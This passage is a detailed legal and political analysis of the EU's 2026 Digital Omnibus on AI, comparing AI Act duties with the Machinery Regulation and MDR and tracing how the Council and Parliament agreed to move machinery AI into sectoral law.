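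Product-safety law offers little protection against bias that injures nobody. Suppose a factory robot's vision model does not recognise wheelchairs and stops the arm whenever one comes near. Everyone is safe, but the employer may decide that a wheelchair user cannot work on that production line. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Machinery Regulation protects health, safety, property and, in some cases, the environment, so the maker could leave this fault uncorrected.

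The AI Act protects fundamental rights in products less than the debate suggested. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for certain systems listed in Annex III, so moving machinery and medical devices into sectoral law would not take that safeguard away from people who work with robots or have mammograms.

### Attacks, oversight and logs

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain overstated the gap when they also listed protection against adversarial attacks among the things missing from the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create danger, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against deliberate corruption. These rules would arguably apply if a saboteur could make workers invisible to the robot's camera by printing a pattern on their vests. Article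 15 of the AI Act is clearer because it names such attacks rather than relying on general wording.

Machinery law gives people a good deal of physical control. Nearly every machine needs an emergency stop. If a self-evolving machine can operate with varying levels of autonomy, it must communicate its planned actions in a way operators understand, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must receive alerts about danger and be able to stop the machine remotely.

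Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the MDR mentions automation bias. This matters most for the mammography program, because a radiologist who trusts it too much may overlook a tumour that it failed to mark. The robot arm slows down without a human decision, so automation bias is hardly an issue there. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, and a notified body could treat automation bias as part of that risk. But a manufacturer could dispute this interpretation, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly covers automation bias.

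The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act on how long some logs must be kept. A self-evolving machine with varying autonomy must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be available for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. However, these data are used only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, while logs under the AI Act also help the provider and the factory notice problems. Makers of all machines must keep records of changes to safety software for five years, but if a robot whose model no longer learns hits someone, those records will not show what its camera detected.

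TÜV AI.Lab was right that the Machinery Regulation's most specific AI rules leave out many trained models. But its rules on malicious attempts, control faults and documentation also apply to frozen models. The gap would also shrink if authorities adopted the broad reading of "self-evolving" that Intertek favours.

### Accidents and monitoring after sale

The MDR's greatest advantage over the Machinery Regulation is the set of duties it places on manufacturers once a product is on the market. They must actively gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. They must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents. These duties could reveal that the mammography program is slowly getting worse, for example because clinics have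 bought new scanners, before any single error is serious enough to report.

The Machinery Regulation has looser rules on monitoring and reporting after sale. Manufacturers must test samples of machines already sold only when they consider the risks high enough, and must keep a register of complaints only "if necessary". They must inform the authorities immediately if they have reason to believe a machine breaks the rules and is dangerous. But if a robot arm injures a worker and its maker believes the arm complies, the Regulation does not require a report. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report a serious injury once it finds a likely link to the AI, whether or not it believes the system complies.

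### The three governments' table on quality management

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain attached a table to their paper that compares the Machinery Regulation with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. They chose this example because supporters of a priority clause wanted the quality system in Annex IX of the Machinery Regulation to count towards Article 17. Their table has nine rows, and these are the ones most relevant to safety:

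| Subject | Machinery Regulation, according to the three governments | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A general principle outside the quality system | A binding risk assessment, repeated until the manufacturer has reduced the risks, though outside the quality system |
| Data governance | Not specified | No procedures for managing data; only the description in the technical file |
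| Monitoring after sale | A register of complaints | Also sample tests and records of faulty and recalled machines, where needed |
| Incidents | Immediate corrective action | Also an immediate report to the authorities if a non-compliant machine is dangerous |
| Scope | Manufacturing | Also design, under the full quality assurance procedure |

Although the table understates the strength of the Machinery Regulation, its main conclusion holds. A manufacturer could have an excellent quality system for welding and assembly and still have no procedure for labelling training images or checking where they came from.

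The comparison is a weaker argument against Germany's February clause, which would have left three of these subjects (risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reports) to the AI Act. The criticism still applies to data governance, which was not among Germany's exceptions.

The three governments also made mistakes about the AI Act. They warned that a transfer would end registration in the EU database under Article 49, but that duty covers systems listed in Annex III, not AI that is high-risk only as part of a product. They cited Article 18 for the duties of importers and authorised representatives, which are in Articles 22 and 23. Those companies would also still have duties after a transfer, since importers of machinery must already check that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment.

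Their broader argument was that two laws can share an objective and still require very different things. The July amendments reflect that concern, since the test in Article 2(13) for limiting AI Act duties compares levels of protection rather than objectives. For medical devices, the Commission will therefore have to make its own comparison with the MDR. The European Parliament and Council let it limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It cannot limit Article 72, on monitoring after sale, even though this is one of the MDR's strongest areas.

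### Would people lose protection in the meantime?

TÜV AI.Lab predicted that even if work began right after the Omnibus, the EU would not finish adding AI requirements to the sectoral laws before 2028 or 2029. The requirements would then apply from the early to mid-2030s, leaving what it called a regulatory vacuum of 5 to 10 years. In the worst case, the EU would never add them, because Parliament's amendment expressed an intention without obliging anyone to act.

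The 5 to 10 years seem to be counted from 2026. But the AI Act's duties for products do not begin until August 2028, so people cannot lose that protection before then. The same forecast therefore gives a gap of roughly two to seven years from that date.

DIGITALEUROPE objected that TÜV AI.Lab had assumed a full legislative procedure for each sector. Under Parliament's plan, the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, which are quicker. DIGITALEUROPE expected any delay beyond the one already in the Omnibus to be "negligible". ZVEI added that the existing system was not ready either, because it lacked standards and notified bodies.

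Both replies have some force, but being able to act quickly doesn't oblige the Commission to do so. The July law does impose that duty for machinery, and if the Commission meets its August 2028 deadline, there will be no gap compared with the AI Act's timetable. Parliament's original plan offered no such assurance for the other eleven laws.

If sector law left a gap in protection for workers, national law could not easily fill it. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, brings together employers, workers, the federal and state governments, and accident insurers. Its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung im Hinblick auf die Vereinfachung der Umsetzung* (2026) explains that the EU fully harmonises product safety but sets only minimum rules for safety at work. Germany could therefore require factories to fence off a robot, but not require manufacturers to train its vision model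 on better data.

KAN's paper responds to the Commission's original proposal and does not discuss the move to Section B. It calls for the AI Act to keep strict requirements that protect workers. KAN argues that machines should be safe by design, with training and protective equipment only as a fallback. It opposes a long delay for AI in products and welcomes the inclusion of Article 17 in the assessment of Section A products, an addition that a transfer would remove. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the German Trade Union Confederation warned the labour minister on 23 March that the transfer would deprive people who work alongside machines of the AI Act's protection.

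### Would each sector get different rules?

On 8 April, 32 organisations published the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They included consumer, digital rights, doctors' and hospital associations, as well as TÜV AI.Lab and two other testing industry bodies. They warned that legislators would have to amend about twelve laws to bring the AI requirements back, and that the results would differ from sector to sector.

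A supplier of people-detection software could, for example, sell one model to makers of lifts, factory robots and patient hoists. Under Section A, all three customers would have to meet the same articles on data, logs and oversight, even though their conformity assessments differed. After a transfer, the supplier could face three versions of those rules, and a worker near the robot might have less protection than a passenger in the lift.

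DIGITALEUROPE and ZVEI replied that applying two laws to one product already causes fragmentation, and that dozens of national authorities can already interpret the AI Act differently. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed to a safeguard in Parliament's text that sectoral rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act's requirements. That wording would have prevented rules stricter than the AI Act's, but not the more lenient ones that critics feared.

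Some differences between sectors would be useful. A rule for mammography can set a balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which would make no sense for a lift. DIGITALEUROPE presents this flexibility as an advantage of the transfer, so it can hardly also promise that the rules would not diverge. The risk of divergence is smaller now that only machinery has moved, and the Commission must keep the level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. But the people-detection supplier already has to follow two sets of rules.

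The open letter wrongly stated that toys with AI safety components would lose their high-risk classification. They would have kept the classification but lost the direct duties attached to it, which matter more for children.

### Would the work on standards start again?

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties partly because the AI standards were late. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain found it ironic that moving the product laws would repeat the delay several times, since each sector would need new standards with separate mandates and timetables.

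DIGITALEUROPE answered that the general standards would cover the AI Act's requirements only in part and might not suit every industry. Committees with knowledge of each sector could adapt them to give manufacturers clearer instructions. This is plausible for medical devices, where the AI Act and the MDR use different concepts of risk and modification. Adapting the standards would still take more work, although the committees could build on the general ones.

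For machinery, using AI Act standards in the interim largely avoids the problem. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, but that its essential safety requirements apply regardless.

### Products that authorities approve before sale

The three governments' most fundamental objection was that Section B suits a different kind of supervision. In civil aviation, for example, a public authority must approve a product before anyone may use it. Most Section A laws instead rely on the manufacturer or a notified body to check the product.

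DIGITALEUROPE and ZVEI replied that the marine equipment law, which is already in Section B, is based on the New Legislative Framework. They also argued that the two systems work similarly in practice, since both require an assessment before sale and use independent bodies and technical standards.

The reply holds for only some products. Even without the AI Act, a notified body will examine the mammography program under the MDR and can ask hard questions about the model. The same is true of a robot that keeps learning. But the maker of the separate people-detection device can assess it under machinery standards without a notified body, and if those standards don't cover training data, no outsider has to look at the data before the device goes on sale. An aircraft manufacturer can never assess its own product this way, so the lack of detailed AI rules is less dangerous in aviation than in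 a factory.

### What vehicles and aviation show

Industry's main precedent is cars and aircraft, which Section B already covers. ZVEI wrote that the approach "already works" there, and DIGITALEUROPE wrote that nobody considers AI in those sectors inconsistent with the rest of the AI Act. Neither named an AI Act requirement that vehicle or aviation law now contains.

In aviation, the EU has drafted such requirements but not finished them. In July 2026 the legislators extended the Commission's duty to take the high-risk requirements "into account" to seven more articles of the main aviation safety law, as the online guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, which it presented as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. These specifications form only a general framework.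 A second proposal, due in 2026, was to add them to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the specifications as a proposal, alongside guidance it was revising. Aviation therefore had a detailed plan but no finished set of AI rules more than two years after the AI Act entered into force.

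The content of that plan supports the case for the transfer. EASA's framework covers the selection, labelling and representativeness of data, cybersecurity, human oversight, monitoring in use, and even fairness and non-discrimination. It warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A sectoral regulator can evidently address nearly everything in Articles 9 to 15 and adapt it to its own industry.

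But EASA is a specialised agency that has worked on AI for years and published its current roadmap in 2023. Machinery has no comparable EU agency, and the Commission has about two years to write the machinery rules. The precedent of cars offers even less support, because Bitkom itself, in its warning about cars, treats the AI requirements in vehicle law as still to come.

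## Why did ten member states object, and how was the dispute settled?

The ten governments expected the transfer to weaken protection, break up a common set of rules and delay the standards. They represent only about 29% of the EU's population and needed more than 35% to block it alone, but nearly all the other governments opposed it too. After the talks had failed once, the Council gave way on machinery but not on medical devices.

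### Who the ten were

Press reports in April 2026 named the ten objectors as Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain also signed the paper discussed in the previous section. *European Commission confident of agreement* (2026), a 5 May report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, listed those three along with Austria, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Hungary, which was not among the ten. For Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania, the April reports are the only source.

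The Council's notes on the negotiations describe the opposition without naming governments, so the ten are better understood as states reported to have objected than as a formal bloc with a joint text.

Spain also belonged to the other group of ten, which had asked in February for clarity on machinery law. Its two positions are compatible, because a government can want the overlap explained and still want the AI Act to apply.

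Denmark, Slovenia and Spain defended the existing text but also offered to support a single application for notified bodies, joint guidelines from the Commission and sectoral authorities, a "bridge" standards mandate covering both the AI Act and sectoral law, and narrow amendments where someone had identified a real duplication. Most of these ideas reappeared in the compromise.

### Could they have blocked the transfer?

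The Council normally adopts a law of this kind by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, as can a smaller group of at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

Ten states are too few for the first method. Eurostat's population figures for January 2025, rounded here, show that they also fall short on the second:

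| Member state | Population (millions) | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 49.1 | 10.9% |
| Romania | 19.0 | 4.2% |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | 4.0% |
| Portugal | 10.7 | 2.4% |
| Greece | 10.4 | 2.3% |
| Austria | 9.2 | 2.0% |
| Denmark | 6.0 | 1.3% |
| Slovakia | 5.4 | 1.2% |
| Slovenia | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Latvia | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| **All ten** | **131.8** | **about 29%** |

A blocking minority must represent roughly 158 million of the EU's approximately 450 million people. The ten objecting states were 26 million short. Hungary would have brought them to only about 31% of the population, but Poland alone would have taken them past the threshold.

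A qualified majority requires votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The ten objecting states therefore did not need Poland to oppose the proposal outright. The rule also made undecided governments important, above all France, which has about 15% of the EU's population. If France had abstained, the ten would comfortably have had a blocking minority.

The Commission's view also mattered because, under the EU treaties, the Council needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission had argued that moving AI requirements into sectoral regimes would weaken the AI Act's design. If it had held that view until the end, a single government could have blocked the transfer.

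### How much support the transfer had

In its Q&A of 9 April, DIGITALEUROPE disputed the claim that the transfer lacked support in the Council. It wrote that France and Czechia were still reviewing their positions, and that economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland were open to the transfer "or to related simplification approaches".

That last phrase covers almost anything, including Germany's priority clause. An economy ministry also does not decide its government's position. Spain's economy ministry was on DIGITALEUROPE's list, yet Spain signed the paper against the transfer.

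The Council's internal record shows much less support for the transfer. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a restricted note of 17 April, reports that delegations had shown "no support" for such a radical change, either at a meeting on 1 April or in their written comments. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* describes a working document that recorded strong opposition from several countries. The two accounts are consistent if a core group objected strongly and most others were unwilling to back the transfer.

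### The Presidency's four options

Parliament and the Council opened negotiations on 26 March, the day Parliament adopted its amendment. They negotiated in trilogues, closed meetings where the two institutions settle a law's text with the Commission's help. By mid-April their officials had agreed on most of the Omnibus, leaving five topics for the politicians. The hardest of these was the two lists in Annex I.

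The Cypriot Presidency prepared a compromise that kept all twelve laws in Section A. It offered Parliament early versions of several changes that later became law: limits on duplicate duties, guidelines on combining procedures, a narrower definition of safety component, and a statement that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure. Under the compromise, providers could also ignore risks that their AI did not affect.

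The note of 17 April listed four options in case Parliament wanted more, and the member states' ambassadors were to say which they could accept. Table.Media reported on the options on 21 April, and the ambassadors discussed them the next day. After the talks failed, the Presidency drew up a second set of options in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), dated 30 April.

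| Option | 17 April | 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| A | The compromise alone | An enlarged compromise alone |
| B | A, plus standards that bridge the AI Act and sectoral law | A, plus a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to limit duplicate duties, now including quality management |
| C | A, plus a clearer limit on which product risks make AI high-risk | B, extended to the other duties of providers and companies in the supply chain |
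| D | C, plus the transfer of some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation" | The transfer of the Machinery Regulation |

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain lacked the votes to block a law, but they helped write Option B, the alternative to the transfer. The April version of Option B repeats the wording of their joint paper almost exactly, including its phrase about "integrated testing procedures". The Presidency wrote that some delegations had suggested parts of its package, and the three were very probably among them.

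### The Council's refusal and the failed trilogue

On 22 April the ambassadors refused to move any of the laws, and the Presidency recorded "near unanimous opposition" to transferring all or some of them. This description is unlikely to be a negotiating tactic, because the Presidency was writing to the same ambassadors who had attended the meeting.

They were more flexible on other points. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* that governments were willing to change the rules on risk classification. The Presidency then offered Parliament the additions from Options B and C but not the transfer in Option D.

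The second trilogue began on 28 April and collapsed after 12 hours, at around two the next morning. According to the Presidency, Parliament briefly seemed close to accepting the offer, but then declared it insufficient and proposed another meeting.

Parliament itself was divided. Digital Watch had earlier reported that looser rules for industry had the support of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the European Conservatives and Reformers, which together were close to a majority. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Arba Kokalari, the EPP's co-rapporteur (one of two members leading Parliament's negotiations), blamed the Council for not being serious about cutting overlapping rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, blamed a "German EPP coup together with the far right". Brando Benifei, an Italian member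 who had negotiated the original AI Act, warned that a complete transfer would create twelve separate sets of rules and wanted to explore alternatives with the Council.

Both institutions were under time pressure. Without a deal, the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III would start on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. Suppliers of recruitment or credit-scoring software would be among the first affected. The manufacturers at the centre of the dispute had another year, because the duties for AI in products were not due until August 2027 under the original timetable. This gave Parliament's negotiators time to reject one offer on the manufacturers' behalf, but a long stalemate would have harmed other companies.

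### Why machinery could be separated

On 30 April, the day after the collapse, ministers met informally in Cyprus. Agence Europe reported that Markus Richter, state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, recommended moving "industrial regulation" and leaving the rest in Section A. This was less than either Parliament's request or the exemption for medical technology and mechanical engineering that heise online had attributed to Merz's political camp. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, repeated that Spain wanted simplification without deregulation.

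Richter did not define industrial regulation, but machinery was the obvious candidate. The Presidency had already used it as its example on 17 April, and several features made it easier to move than the other eleven laws:

- The Machinery Regulation already had some AI rules, so the Commission would not have to start from nothing.
- Moving it left toys in Section A, which avoided the most sensitive consumer issue.
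- Machinery AI raises fewer questions about fundamental rights. The Presidency itself used a safety component in a machine as its example of AI that may not meaningfully affect most of them.
- Medical devices, the other main concern of German industry, already had a separate bill.

These features explain why the transfer was politically possible, but they do not fill the gaps in machinery law on training data or show that the transfer was safe.

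Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) links the exclusion of machinery to calls from Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of machines for producing computer chips. The Netherlands was among the ten objecting states, so a concession on machinery would have given a major Dutch company what it had asked for.

### The deal of 6 to 7 May

The ambassadors met again on 6 May to consider the second set of options, and the third trilogue followed the same day. The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. They agreed to move machinery and leave the other eleven laws where they were.

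The result combined Options C and D from the note of 30 April, so the Council conceded nearly everything the Presidency had put forward, including the transfer that ambassadors had rejected two weeks earlier. Enough governments must have changed their minds about machinery by then, although the notes do not show which. France's position is the hardest to trace. It was undecided in early April and is unlikely to have openly supported the transfer on 22 April, when opposition was "near unanimous", but the notes do not show when or why it accepted the change for machinery.

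The two institutions also traded concessions on other subjects. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what is really on the table as trilogues begin*, a comparison by the law firm A&O Shearman, covers the opening positions on safety components and notified bodies. The same firm's *The trilogue deal is done* (2026) reports the outcome on the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models.

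| Subject | Parliament in March | Council in March | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in Section A | Move all twelve | Move none | Machinery moves |
| AI used only for convenience or optimisation | Not a safety component unless its failure creates a safety risk | No such rule | Close to Parliament's text |
| Single application for notified bodies | Delete it | Keep it | Kept |
| AI systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model | National authorities may step in if the AI Office does not act | AI Office alone | AI Office alone, with exceptions |
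| Extra time for existing generative systems to mark their output | Until 2 November 2026 | Until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 December 2026 |

In the main dispute, Parliament got its way on one of the twelve laws, and it also won a narrower high-risk class in every sector. The Council kept the AI Act's direct rules for the other laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Germany got most of what Richter had requested, but not its priority clause. A manufacturer can rely on a matching sectoral rule only after the Commission decides that the rule protects people at least as well as the AI Act does.

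*EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described these decisions as implementing acts, as the Presidency had proposed. By June, the Commission was calling them delegated acts. The change favours Parliament, which can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised both parts of the compromise (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). It objected that machines whose failure could hurt people would escape AI supervision, and that the Commission had gained a way to deregulate further without a new law. The second criticism is only partly right, because the Commission can limit particular duties but cannot remove whole products from the Act. It can limit those duties only if the overall level of protection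 does not fall, though the Commission itself judges whether this condition is met. The technology lobby CCIA, by contrast, complained to Reuters that the deal did not go far enough.

### Adoption in June

The ambassadors approved the provisional deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), which gives no vote count, proposed that ministers approve the law as an "A" item, meaning without debate. The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June.

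None of the ten member states had a statement entered in the minutes, as governments that dislike a law can do, according to the addendum to the Council of the European Union's note. This suggests that they found the result acceptable, though it does not prove that all ten voted in favour. Belgium, the only government to submit a statement, supported the compromise and called the new ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images a precondition for its support. It regretted the delay in marking AI-generated content and the rules on detecting bias, but did not mention machinery.

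The Commission submitted the other statement. It welcomed the agreement but was "deeply concerned" about two deadlines in August 2027, one for limiting duplicate duties and the other for the guidelines on combining the two laws. The Presidency had proposed the first deadline in Option B to reassure Parliament. The Commission feared that a fixed date would turn a continuing review into a one-off exercise, and could prevent it from acting on overlaps that appeared later, as sectoral laws gained new AI rules.

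## What is the law for AI in machinery now?

High-risk AI in machinery is now exempt from most of the AI Act, and the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council made this change on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's duties for products had not yet taken effect, so manufacturers did not have to change anything immediately.

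Recital 42 of the amending law gives the reasons. Parliament and Council wanted to avoid overlaps and thought the "specific nature" of machinery called for a sectoral approach. They did not explain how machinery differs from lifts or pressure equipment, which stayed in Section A. In the same recital, they insisted on a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act.

### What the Commission must add

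The main obligation is in a new third paragraph of Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, which lists the essential requirements for machinery. Article 8 also specifies which parts of the AI Act these requirements must reflect.

| AI Act rules | Must the machinery rules reflect them? |
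|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 (requirements for the system) | Yes, where relevant |
| Article 17 (quality management) | Yes, where relevant |
| Article 19 (keeping logs) | Yes, where relevant |
| Articles 72 and 73 (monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents) | Yes, where relevant |
| Article 25 (cooperation by suppliers of AI components) | Not listed |
| Article 26 (duties of deployers) | Not listed |
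| Article 99 (fines) | Not listed |

This mandate is stronger than the one for aviation because the Commission must ensure by a fixed date that the requirements "are reflected". The Commission still has some discretion, because it decides which requirements are relevant and does not have to copy their wording.

Annex III mostly describes how to design and build a machine, so some of the listed articles fit awkwardly into it. An inspector can test a robot's emergency stop, but a duty to report accidents concerns what the company does. Parliament and Council clearly wanted such duties included, since they listed the articles by number. If the Commission carries over all of Article 73, a robot maker will have to report a serious injury even if it believes the robot complies with the rules.

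### An exemption now, similar duties later

Until the delegated acts apply, the transfer works as an exemption. After that, manufacturers should have largely the same duties under another law. EUROGIP says legislators aim to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, and that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. Hannover Messe, the trade fair where Merz had promised relief, likewise told companies in *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) that the obligations "do not disappear".

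The Commission's mandate also omits some important rules, such as the one on suppliers in Article 25 of the AI Act. If the robot maker bought its vision model from a software company, Article 25 would have required that company to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the robot maker needed to comply. The robot maker now has to negotiate for these itself, even though the new machinery rules may require it to know how the supplier trained the model.

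Article 26 of the AI Act also no longer covers the factory that uses the robot. It would have required the factory to assign competent people to oversee the AI and to inform workers before using it. Workplace safety law may impose similar duties, but the delegated acts cannot easily do so, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machinery, not employers.

The penalties will also differ. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a law firm's overview, a company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the Machinery Regulation, each member state sets its own penalties.

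### Can a health and safety annex protect fundamental rights?

The AI Act's protections for fundamental rights are the hardest part to move into machinery law. Biases that affect safety fit easily into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. For example, if a robot's vision model often misses short workers, its arm may hit them. A robot that needlessly stops for wheelchairs is harder to cover because it injures nobody.

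One argument for covering the wheelchair case is that Article 8 requires the Commission to take the AI Act's objectives into account, including protecting fundamental rights. The required level of protection must also be consistent with the AI Act, which covers discrimination.

However, Article 8 only lets the Commission add "health and safety requirements". The AI Act's objectives can guide how the Commission uses that power, but they can hardly widen it. The EU treaties allow a delegated act to change only the non-essential elements of a law. A manufacturer could argue in court that a general duty to prevent discrimination goes beyond the Machinery Regulation's purpose. The Commission will therefore probably carry over the rules on bias only as far as bias affects safety.

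Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias. Read literally, Article 2(2) excludes high-risk AI in machinery from Article 4a, so robot makers could not rely on it. A robot maker that wanted to test its model on images of identifiable wheelchair users might need another legal basis under data protection law.

### What a robot maker must do, and when

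The robot maker's duties change twice in the next two years and depend on whether the vision model keeps learning after sale. The last column of the table is based on the narrow reading of "self-evolving", under which a frozen model built into an ordinary robot is not high-risk.

| Period | Law | Model that keeps learning | Frozen model built into the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive | General safety requirements; the maker assesses the robot itself | The same |
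| From 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply | Machinery Regulation as adopted in 2023 | A notified body assesses the robot; extra rules on self-evolving behaviour and logs | The maker assesses the robot itself; rules on control faults, malicious attempts and documentation |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation with the new AI requirements | The notified body also checks the AI requirements | Unchanged, because the new requirements cover only high-risk AI |

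The January 2027 date applies to each machine separately, so if a maker sells one robot on 19 January and an identical one the next day, the second must comply with the new Regulation. A self-learning robot will then need a certificate from a notified body. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone that requirement for AI safety functions by at least 24 months. The Omnibus did not postpone it.

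During the second period, the maker will have no harmonised machinery standards on AI to follow. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, point out that it must still assess the risks. They advise using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, considering the latest science and technology. The robot maker should therefore already be testing whether its model recognises crouching workers.

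From August 2028, robot makers could be worse off in one respect than makers of medical AI. The AI Act's exception for models already on sale covers only duties under the AI Act. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation applies to each machine when it is sold, so a robot design on sale since 2026 would have to meet the new AI requirements as soon as they apply. The Commission could prevent this by including a transitional rule in the delegated acts.

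### Borrowed standards

Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers use AI Act standards until machinery has its own standards on high-risk AI. If they follow the AI Act standards, authorities must presume that their AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

This presumption has almost no effect for now, because the Commission has not yet added the requirements and most of the AI Act standards are still drafts. It will become useful once the delegated acts apply, if more standards are ready by then.

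It is also unclear when the presumption ends. On a strict reading, if the Commission cited a first machinery standard on AI that covered only logging, manufacturers could no longer rely on AI Act standards for data or human oversight either. Replacing the standards topic by topic would make more sense, since otherwise the first new standard would leave manufacturers with less to rely on than before.

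### Tests in real factories

The new Article 60a of the AI Act allows member states to let companies test the high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions before sale. The robot maker could, for example, install the arm in a customer's factory and count how often it fails to detect a person. The member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the maker must agree a testing plan with the national authority.

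These tests check whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15, which no longer bind the robot maker directly. They are still useful preparation for 2028, because the new machinery requirements must reflect the same articles.

Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), contains no such framework. Its rules on real-world tests cover the uses listed in Annex III and products in Section A. The provider of the mammography program can submit a test plan and treat it as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, but the robot maker cannot use this procedure.

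### Is there a gap in protection?

Trade unions believe the transfer has already left workers with less protection. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls the time until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but does not recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed.

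The example shows why logs and good training data matter, but the transfer did not cause this gap, because the AI Act's own duties would not have started before August 2028 either. The Omnibus postponed those duties by a year for every product in Annex I, not only machinery, so workers lost a year of protection.

Even after 2028, the new machinery requirements might not cover the forklift if its built-in model no longer learns, because the narrow reading of "self-evolving" could exclude it. ETUC fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The July definition still includes such braking because its purpose is to prevent injury, so the meaning of "self-evolving" is the greater risk for forklift drivers.

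ETUC also claims that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. But in its response to industry's request for a postponement, ETUC emphasised that the Regulation "expressly addresses" cybersecurity and AI.

### What if the delegated acts are late?

If the new requirements were not in force by 2 August 2028, there would be a gap in the law. The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements would still apply, but Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act would not, because the legislators did not adopt Hacker and colleagues' idea of returning sectors that miss the deadline to Section A. AI Act standards could not fill the gap because, as ETUC notes in Social Europe, a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

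To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission must adopt the delegated act and send it to Parliament and Council by the start of April 2028, because they have two months to object and either can extend this by another two months. If the Commission waits until then, manufacturers will have only a few months to redesign their products and find a notified body. If Parliament or Council objects, the act cannot enter into force, and the Commission has to try again.

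The Commission could still act after missing the deadline, because its power to do so runs for five years from July 2026 and is renewable. Parliament, Council or a member state could also sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the judgment came two years after the deadline, so a lawsuit would be a slow way to protect workers.

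No draft of the machinery requirements was public by early December 2026. ETUC writes that the Commission has "launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation, but it gives no details and calls for a timetable and milestones. ETUC may just mean the task that Article 8 sets. The Commission's Expert Group on Machinery helps draft delegated acts, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The group includes representatives of member states, industry associations, standardisation organisations and notified bodies. ETUC wants trade unions and occupational safety experts to take part too.

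### Who supervises machinery AI in Germany?

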